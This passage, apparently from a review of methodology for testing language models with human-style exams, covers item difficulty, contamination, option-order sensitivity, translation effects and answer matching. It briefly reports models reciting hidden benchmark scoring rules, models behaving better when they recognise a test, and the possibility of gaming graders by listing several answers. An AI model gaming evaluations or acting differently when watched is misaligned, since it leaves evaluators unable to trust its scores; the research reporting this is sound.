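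DIF between people and models goes out of date much faster than DIF between groups of people, because models change quickly. Long calculations at school level are no longer a weakness of the strongest models. By January 2026, when the testing ended, the best of these three rarely gave a wrong answer because it had misread a diagram, although the misreadings themselves were not rare. On one item, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right answer every time, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options. Google released the version of Gemini 3 Pro that the physicists tested and withdrew it less than four months later, and several generations of models have followed since the testing. The advantage on items with misconception traps is likely to last, since it comes from knowing the subject.

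### Whether hard items are hard for models

DIF analysis picks out particular items. A broader approach is to rank all the items on a test by difficulty, once for people and once for models, and compare the two orders. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as a class of students and estimated item difficulties from their right and wrong answers with a Rasch model:

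| Test | Items | Rank correlation with difficulty for people | Share of people's hardest third that over 90% of models got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% |

The mismatch is almost entirely in items that are harder for people than for models. Among the third of items that people found easiest, more than half of the models got the item wrong in at most 1.3% of cases on any test.

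Some of these correlations are low partly because the models found most items easy. Over 90% of the models solved about three-quarters of the medical items, which leaves little difference in difficulty by which to rank those items. The SAT data also sort difficulty for people into only three levels, which makes the comparison less precise. Harder tests or weaker models might show more agreement, but not necessarily much more. Säuberli and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which can vary even when the model always picks it. On reading items for intermediate learners of English, this probability correlated with the share of people who answered correctly at 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model. Most other correlations were weaker, and on some fourth-grade history items they were negative, meaning that the models tended to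 give the correct answer a higher probability on items that pupils found harder. The 18 models resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

So a test maker can't assume that a model will solve the easy items if it solves the hard ones, or that it will find the items labeled hard difficult. Martínez's explanation for the bar exam, that a closed-book test is practically open-book for a model, is also a likely reason for the medical results.

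### Different wrong answers

Tufino and colleagues also compared which wrong options people and models chose. Students spread their errors over several distractors, while a model that failed an item tended to pick the same one each time. On an item about liquid in a container on a frictionless slope, GPT-5.2 without reasoning mode chose E in 93% of runs, whereas the students' most common wrong answer was A, at 30%. GPT-5.2 gave one particular wrong answer in at least 40% of runs on six items, and none of these answers was the students' most common wrong choice.

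The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that went to option k. H is 0 if every answer is the same, and 2 if four options are equally popular. Across the 21 items, H was lower for each model than for the students (p < 0.005).

This finding is less striking than it sounds. H counts correct answers too, so a model that is nearly always right will have a low H whichever wrong answers it gives. The comparison is also between 30 runs of one model and 267 different people, and one student who answered the same item 30 times would probably be consistent too. The choice of distractor is more informative, although the students took the test in Italian and the models took an English translation, whose wording misled GPT-5.2 on at least one item.

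Other studies find more overlap. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option questions from six subjects, with records of what students had chosen. When the models got a question wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. Predicting students' errors seems to be about as hard for models as matching them when answering normally. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model named the most common wrong answer for 50% of questions with three distractors. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated and real students had the same most common wrong answer on only 31% to 47% of mathematics items.

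These results are compatible. Liu and colleagues tested models that often failed, and a model that knows a subject poorly may well repeat mistakes common in human writing. The stronger models in the physics study rarely failed for that reason. Most of their errors came from misreading a drawing, which a student who can see the drawing has no reason to do.

A teacher who sees many pupils choose option A in the coat question knows which misconception to correct. A strong model will rarely choose it, so the option does little to separate strong models from one another. If a model does choose it, that choice alone is poor evidence that the model has the misconception. In the drone item, GPT-5.2 chose the option saying that the answer depended on the actual speeds. That choice would suggest that a student had trouble with relative motion, but in its written reasoning the model applied correct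 physics to the wrong picture.

### Models as pilot test takers

If the same items were hard for a model as for people, and it made the same mistakes, test makers could avoid the cost of a human pilot. Li and colleagues tried to achieve this by telling models to answer like weak students, but accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 95.8% of the Cambridge reading items right normally and 95.7% with that instruction.

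Specifying what the student doesn't know works better. Zhou and colleagues divided the subtraction of fractions into five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, and told the model which ones its simulated student had mastered. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in thinking mode, the rank correlation between simulated and real item difficulties rose from 0.24 to 0.86 with randomly chosen skill profiles, and to 0.90 when each profile was as common in the simulation as among the real students. But the team estimated these frequencies from the same student answers it was trying to reproduce, which a test maker with no pilot data wouldn't have. The test also had only 15 items, which researchers have studied since 1990, and the profiles made the difficulty ranking slightly worse for one of the eight model configurations.

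Simulated answers can also do well on the usual statistics and still differ from real people's answers. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had an OpenAI model simulate 1,300 Korean adults rating how well they could do 14 digital tasks, such as sending a file. The answers were highly consistent, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.94. But the simulated adults almost never chose the lowest of the four ratings, which 6,245 real adults had used for 14% to 22% of their answers. Among real people over 60 with no more than primary schooling, 86% gave the lowest rating to every computer task, while none of their simulated counterparts did. A developer who relied on the simulation would have merged the two lowest ratings and been unable to tell the least skilled people apart. Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem.

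A pilot also has to measure each item's discrimination. According to *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models have trouble judging this for reading comprehension items. For now, simulations are best suited to sorting a large pool of draft items before people see them, as Zhou and colleagues and *Take Out Your Calculators* also propose.

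It isn't clear whether better models will make better stand-ins for students. *Take Out Your Calculators* found that models that were weaker at mathematics mostly simulated students more accurately, presumably because they have some real difficulty with the problems. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite when the prompt listed the student's skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro could simulate students across almost the whole range of ability, while a small Qwen model from Alibaba scored only about as well as the average child even when told that its student had mastered all five skills.

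## Wording, test conditions and prior exposure

In an exam hall, all candidates get new questions and the same time limit, cannot use notes, and take the test once, usually trying to do well. Someone testing a model has to decide on each of these conditions.

Whether a condition is part of the construct depends on what the score is meant to measure. Letting people use a calculator on the coat question spoils it as a test of mental arithmetic, but not as a test of whether they can check a shop's advertised discount. Other conditions are so familiar that test writers overlook them. Fauss points out that people writing a critical thinking test may allow for differences in literacy but assume that everyone can count and knows the compass directions. Language models are highly literate but may lack such basic skills, so a model could lose points for reasons unrelated to critical thinking.

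### Seeing the question before the test

Prior exposure to an item is a source of construct-irrelevant variance on almost any test, because a pupil who remembers that the answer was B can get a percentages question right without knowing anything about percentages. AI researchers call it contamination when test items or their answers are in a model's training data or in sources the model can search.

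A model may have read the coat question with its answer, or a near copy, such as a problem about a bicycle whose price falls and then rises by 30%. Or it may have read only a textbook chapter on percentages. Pupils are supposed to learn from such chapters, so that knowledge is part of the construct. Near copies are harder to judge, because pupils practice on old exam papers too.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports exact memorization of test items in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same test in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and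 the reference answer without having them in the prompt. By this measure, ERNIE had memorized 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. A model that doesn't reproduce an item may still have seen it.

When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a memorized item without relying on memory. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score to 3.7%, an unrealistically low estimate of its programming ability.

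Scoring rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, requires a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checks. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this could have been a good guess. But according to a model grader, Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, whereas its predecessor did so on only one.

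Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the effect of near copies by adding them to training data. They rewrote half of the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and mixed the new versions into ordinary training examples. Each item had four copies per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for a programming test in a real training set. Three small open models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR, which had no copies in the data, than the same models trained without the copies. For one of the three, part of the gap arose because training without the copies lowered its score. In a separate experiment, training on text that merely resembled the items made little difference to MuSR scores.

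It isn't clear whether this gain is construct-irrelevant. One of the models did no better on a related set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had learned something specific to MuSR, but its scores on those puzzles were close to chance anyway. Training on near copies of one programming test raised accuracy on a different one from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. Developers can't easily remove near copies from their training data, because no standard filter caught more than 6.5% of those that Spiesberger and colleagues found in an open training set.

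Heavy practice can also change what a test measures, even without any copying. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can solve it by routine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes the related point that memory undermines a score most when the score is used to support a claim about how the model reaches its answers. Routine is not a problem for someone who only needs the model to calculate discounts correctly.

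### Original items against new versions

Developers rarely publish their training data, so testers often look for contamination by comparing scores on original items with scores on new ones. *AlgoBench* (2026) compares scores on programming problems with scores on newly built variants. *Benchleaking* reran a comparison on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used older versions of the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and one from after every model's training data ended.

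| Items | Model | Correct on original or older items | Correct on new items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming problems from 2020 | GPT-4o | 82.4% | 44.2% |
| Programming problems from 2024 | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.7% |
| Altered coding tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Altered coding tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| LSAT | GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

A lower score on new items suggests memory only if they are no harder than the old ones. In the first two rows, GPT-4o did much better on original problems from 2020 than on those from 2024, but about equally well on the variants of both. If rewriting made problems from both years harder by the same amount, about 15 points of the drop from the 2020 originals to their variants are due to the originals' age, most likely because the model had seen them more often. The remaining 23 points could reflect either memory or harder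 variants. The altered coding tasks have no such comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the drop on them is due to memory.

Another way to check the difficulty of new versions is to give them to people. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a study of letter puzzles, such as working out how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". When the researchers scrambled the alphabet, GPT models from a few years ago did much worse than before, but people did about as well, so the new puzzles were not much harder in general.

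GPT-5's LSAT results show no sign of memorization, but they could not have revealed a large effect. The model scored 98.7% on a new test, so having seen an old one could raise its score by at most 1.3 percentage points.

A large drop in score can also mislead. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model solved 58.5% of older problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after it was trained. The model's reasoning reached a conclusion 62% of the time on the older problems and 37% on the new ones, which accounts for almost all of the difference. When it did, the answer was right at least 90% of the time on both sets. The paper concludes that the new problems were probably harder. That is plausible, but familiarity with the older problems could also have helped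 the model finish them.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat contamination as a form of DIF. A model that has memorized an item should lose more than other models when the item is paraphrased. They reanalyzed the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 items from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending for a passage, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because the paraphrases were harder. After subtracting an uncontaminated model's gap between the two wordings, they found an effect of 19 points in models deliberately trained on test items and none in models trained on legitimate practice material. They detected models trained on the paraphrases only by comparing those models' scores with their scores on newly written items.

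The ranking of the 47 models was almost the same with either wording, with a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination inflates scores about equally for all models. Their data support the claim that any inflation was about equal, but not that there was any, because the method can't distinguish equal contamination of all 47 models from no contamination. The models are old, mostly from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. ERNIE shows that one heavily contaminated model can still distort a ranking, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites a cleaned-up version of the MMLU benchmark that changed the order of models.

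Newer models still show signs of prior exposure to benchmark items. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model must fill in a hidden distractor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the exact wording much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated items.

### Wording, layout and option order

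Reading the question correctly is part of the construct on a reading test. People barely notice changes such as labeling an option "(1)" instead of "A.", and coping with them is almost never part of what a test is meant to measure.

Language models used to look extremely sensitive to prompt wording, partly because of how testers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts. Google's small Gemma-2 model seemed to score from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the prompt. But that scoring method compared only the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When a model grader read the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's score across the prompts fell from 28 points to half a point.

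However, a model's average score can stay steady even when its answers to individual questions change with the prompt. People checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark and found that 27% of the questions got a right answer with some prompts and a wrong one with others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. These changes mostly cancel out in a total score, but they matter to anyone who studies single items.

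The order of the options can matter too. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering options cut performance by 13% to 75%.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. On 1,140 MMLU questions, GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 20.3%. Telling it to reason first lowered the rate by 7.2 points and raised accuracy from 82% to 89%. The same instruction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 6.5 points but barely changed its flip rate, which stayed above 50%.

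Strong reasoning models are much steadier. When Ku shuffled the options of 1,037 older LSAT questions, GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on only five. Its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points whether the prompt was just the question, told it to act as an expert LSAT instructor and reason through every option, or told it to reply with one letter. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning switched on 308 questions, although its total score moved by less than a point. Many of those changes were probably random, since the model gave the same answer in five identical runs for only 35% of the questions.

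For the strongest models, order and layout no longer matter much on questions they find easy. There is less evidence about hard questions, where more answers could change. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. The order of the two designs still affected the choices of several frontier models, and the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the most visible.

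Small models that answer without reasoning still have this problem. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Rearranging only the options that the model treated as almost impossible changed 15.3%, while the plausible ones kept their positions and letters. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that labels and separators alone can make results unstable.

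### Translated items

Translation can make some items harder and leave others unchanged. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for this effect in about 100 open models using two translated benchmarks: MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, and a sample of 400 MMLU questions in seven languages.

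The researchers estimated item difficulties in each language with a Rasch model. They aligned the English scale with each of the others, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, so that a language that is harder overall doesn't produce DIF on every item. They then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder in the other language than in English.

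On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items showed DIF relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. For MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The typical shift on MGSM was large, at 1.14 units on the Rasch scale. A shift of that size toward greater difficulty would lower a model's chance of solving an item from 50% in English to about 24%.

These percentages exclude the anchors, which the team chose for their stability. If none of the anchors had DIF, the rate for all 250 MGSM items would be about 36%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected. The study compares the same models' results on different language versions of a test, so it isn't evidence of DIF between people and models.

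A model's trouble with Swahili wording is part of the construct for someone who wants to use the model in Swahili. If the aim is to measure mathematical ability regardless of language, it is construct-irrelevant, and so are translation mistakes. Differential item functioning (DIF) statistics can't be used to distinguish trouble with the wording from translation mistakes.

### Setup, tools and effort

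The way a tester connects a model to a test can matter more than the wording of the items. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. The higher score shows what the model can do in a setup that suits it, which is what a company building a product around it needs to know. The lower score is the one to compare with other models' results in the standard setup, but it isn't a purer measure of Astra's ability, because a standard setup may suit some models better than others.

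Comparisons with people raise the same issue. In an earlier ARC test, people saw colored grids, while models received the colors as numbers because they did much better that way. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on that test, but it used far more computing than the official contest allowed and cost nearly $5,000 per task. Giving test takers the format that suits them is fair if the construct is abstract reasoning, but not if it includes vision. The cost matters if the score is meant to predict practical use.

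Most exams have a time limit mainly for practical reasons, although for some jobs speed is part of what the exam is meant to measure. The closest equivalent for a model is its reasoning budget, the amount of text it may write before answering. When Ku switched reasoning off, accuracy on the new LSAT fell from 98.7% to 93.5% for GPT-5 and to 90.9% for Claude Opus 4. On the larger set of older questions, the drops were only 3.4 and 2.5 points. A score obtained with a large reasoning budget is a fair measure of what the model can do, but a poor guide to how a cheaper version that answers immediately will perform.

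Human candidates also get one attempt per sitting, whereas a tester can run a model many times. One way to use this is to take the most common answer, which raised GPT-5's accuracy on the older LSAT questions from 97.3% to 99.0% with five runs. Programmers often use a more generous measure called pass@5, which gives credit if any of five attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

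1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Someone guessing at random on the coat question would pass 76% of the time under this rule. In one comparison in *AlgoBench*, GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.5% with one attempt to 81.8% with five. That is less than the 95% the formula predicts, because a model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly. GPT-4o didn't improve. Giving credit for any success makes sense when a user can run the programs and keep the one that works, but it is misleading for legal advice, where the client can't tell which of five answers is right.

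Test writers also have to decide which tools the model may use. A model that can run code will multiply 0.8 by 1.2 without error, and one that can search the web may find the item and its answer key. Looking up a published key is contamination during the test, whatever the item is meant to measure. If the model will be able to run code or consult reference works in actual use, the test should allow that too.

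People and models differ in memory and stamina too. A closed-book rule can't remove what a model learned in training. Ku also sent each LSAT question as a separate request, even when several questions shared a passage, so no model could tire or learn from earlier questions. Fatigue probably lowers some people's LSAT scores, and this effect is construct-irrelevant if the test is meant to measure reasoning alone.

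Effort is usually construct-irrelevant too, since a bored pupil can score below their ability. With a model, the tester partly sets the effort, but the model may also act differently because it recognizes a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a cybersecurity scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less than older ones and more often said they were being tested. Their better behavior may therefore not carry over to real use.

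## Picking an option, guessing and producing an answer

A pupil can get the coat question right without reading it. Writers often make distractors by changing one part of the correct answer. Option B, "4% lower", shares its number with C and its direction with D, so a pupil who knows this habit will pick B. If the teacher removes the options, the pupil has to do the arithmetic.

### Picking, checking and producing

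Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish three tasks that a test can set. A model produces an answer when it has only the stem, checks an answer when it decides whether one proposed answer is correct, and picks an answer when it chooses from a list that is sure to contain a correct one. A model that checked perfectly could also pick perfectly, by checking every option. But a model that picks perfectly may check poorly, because the correct option only has to look better than the distractors.

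*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found this gap in the models of the time. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked it about each option separately. On questions from MMLU, GPT-4o accepted the key as correct 95% of the time but rejected the distractors only 73% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 42%. A general tendency to say yes could explain part of this, but it can't explain why GPT-4o chose "None of the above" only about 60% of the time when that option replaced the key.

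Adding "none of the above" to every item only partly fixes the problem, because it can create a new way to score points without knowledge. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the same replacement in exam questions for doctors and other health professionals. Nearly all of their 21 models did worse on the altered questions. But MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on the altered Polish questions, apparently because it chooses "None of the answers is correct" too often.

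### What multiple choice can test

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, conclude that multiple choice suits tests of reading comprehension and objective facts. It also suits models whose job is to choose, such as those that grade answers or rank search results. They consider it a poor fit for writing and programming, where the model has to produce something, and for subjective questions. One of their examples asks how Ash will feel after passing a test that Ash had failed before. The key is "accomplished", but people rated "proud" as more plausible. In earlier research they cite, people rated a distractor the most plausible option in over 20% of such commonsense items.

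They also object that multiple choice doesn't resemble what people use models for. Multiple-choice questions made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, but they estimate that only about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare something. This argument is weaker than the others, because a test can be useful without resembling the task. Many countries, for example, test learner drivers' knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It matters more whether a model that picks the right answer could also have produced it.

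Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend two formats from education to replace standard multiple-choice items. The first, the constructed-response item, has no options. The second keeps the options but asks the model to justify its choice. A lucky guess with a bad explanation then earns less, and a wrong choice with a good explanation can earn some credit. Scoring an explanation is much harder than checking which letter the model chose.

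### Answering without the question

Choices-only accuracy is how often a model picks the key when it sees the options without the stem. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) measured it for four language models on three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, with a margin of up to 33 percentage points.

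Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If a test had no separate training items, they trained the model on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half.

| Test | Options per item | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Equivalent share of keys known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
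| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The last column makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. It is the share of keys that the model would have to know from the options if it guessed blindly on all other items:

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

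Here k is the number of options. By this measure, the options in MMLU-Pro reveal considerably more about the key than those in MMLU, although MMLU-Pro has more distractors. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional ones, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by a model are easier to tell from the key. In one MMLU-Pro item on cell biology, the key is much longer than the other nine options.

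Another item asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen slowly doubles its volume at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated the gain for the gas alone, about 2.9 joules per kelvin, and chose the nearest option, 3.2. The correct option is the only one of the ten without a unit, so a model could have used that difference to pick it without any physics.

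Exams written for people can have this problem too. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the options from Iranian medical residency exams. Without any special training, the model picked the key 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It reached 46.8% in medical ethics, where options that mention informed consent tend to be right and options that suggest withholding information from the patient tend to be wrong.

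Removing items that models can answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily help. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, selected partly because models that were prompted, but not trained for the task, did worse when given only its options. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer from the options alone got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### A shortcut or an inference?

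High choices-only accuracy shows that the key differs from the distractors in some way that a model can learn, but not that a model relies on this difference when it can also read the question. Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone without the extra training and 41% with it.

A more direct check uses pairs of items with the same options but different keys. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber give an example with the options "the sun" and "rain". One item asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the stem will choose the same option both times and get one item wrong. They cite an earlier experiment with pairs of commonsense questions in which no model's high rank was due to shortcuts in the options.

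How a model finds the key also matters. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three tests, with and without the stems. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC's school science questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning by three of the models.

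Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked which of them could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

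More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question was. When a model guessed at the question and then chose the key, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a distractor. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it is using some of the knowledge the item was meant to test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore argue that choices-only accuracy can't show by itself that a test or a model is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also prompts the model to guess the missing question and uses a model grader to check the guess.

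This reply is convincing for models that reason before they answer, with two reservations. A model may reconstruct a question because it saw the item in training. No guess repeated a question word for word, which makes simple memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, although this reasoning passed three standard checks.

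The reply is less convincing against Chandak and colleagues' results. They also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that doesn't write out reasoning, and it did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2 and MMLU, probably by learning surface patterns. Choices-only accuracy therefore overstates how much models rely on shortcuts, but it is still a useful warning about the items.

### Matching an answer to a reference

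The simplest way to stop a model from exploiting the options is to remove them, but the tester then needs a way to score free text. In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the first model's answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. The second model can do this without solving the problem. For the coat question, it only has to recognize that "you'd pay 96% of the original price" means the same as "4% lower".

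Chandak and colleagues' instructions require the answer to contain everything in the reference. The answer may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", and numbers may differ by up to 1%.

The researchers compared scoring methods on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem, and a rule-based program determined whether its free answer was correct. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program:

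| Scoring method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
| --- | --- |
| The model picks from the options | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the reference | 0.98 |

Scott's π measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

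π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the two scorings agree. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and m is the average of the shares that the two scorings count as correct. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A grader who marks every answer as correct agrees with the truth on 70% of them, but m is then 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745, so π is −0.18. A grader who marks 70 answers as correct and agrees with the truth on 90 gets a π of 0.76. Cohen's κ, a more common measure, calculates chance agreement from each grader's own rate of "correct" marks. For the same Pₒ and m, κ is higher when the grader's rate is further from the true rate, which is why Chandak and colleagues avoid it.

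The value of 0.26 comes from comparing two attempts at each problem, one with options and one without, which often had different results. It doesn't mean that the multiple-choice scoring was inaccurate. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the key but couldn't produce the answer. Some mismatches would also have occurred between two free attempts. The graders and matchers judged the same free answer that the program scored, which makes high agreement easier. The program also relies on the reference answer, so a π of 0.97 means that a small model can compare mathematical answers about as well as the program does. If the reference is wrong, both will make the same mistake.

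Total scores can hide such differences. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 50% when measured by judging each option separately and about 52% when measured by answer matching. But the low π of 0.43 shows that the two methods often differed on which problems the model got right.

For questions answered in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a high-quality subset of GPQA. Recent models that matched answers to references agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Models that graded without a reference did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

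When the options were removed from the GPQA questions that worked without them, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested in 2025 got 60%. Blind guessing explains only part of the difference, since a model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest would score 70% with four options. The remainder must come from elimination, partial knowledge or cues in the options.

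Some models also changed places in the rankings, so the choice of format can affect which model a customer buys. Answer matching wasn't more expensive than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer answers when they were given options.

### When matching fails

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered, and other stems don't make clear how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they examined, and the rest were disproportionately about science and mathematics. The high agreement with human graders holds only for questions with a single correct answer, though that answer may be worded in different ways.

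If a question has several correct answers, the tester has to list them all, or the matcher will reject some of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that even a short factual answer may fail an exact comparison because the list of accepted names is incomplete. Summaries, translations and proofs have too many correct versions to list. For some tasks, it is also easier to check an answer directly than to compare it with a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a grader can look for the loop, while deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can be very hard.

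Matching an answer to a reference can also miss errors in the rest of the answer. Lasik and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade open-ended answers to Polish medical questions, using the exam's own answers as the reference. The model accepted 270 of 743 answers, while physicians accepted 220. Agreement was substantial but well short of perfect (κ = 0.65). A senior physician examined 74 disagreements. Some answers contained the right diagnosis plus a harmful or false addition, some were less specific than the reference, and some used medical terms that don't exist. The model tended to grade by overlap with the reference and miss these problems.

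This is compatible with Chandak and colleagues' results, because the physicians were judging whether an answer was medically correct, which is a broader question than whether it matched. A tester who wants to know if an answer is safe to follow needs that broader judgment. A model could also try to pass by naming several possible answers, and Chandak and colleagues didn't test how well their matchers reject such responses.

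### Questions about an invented organ

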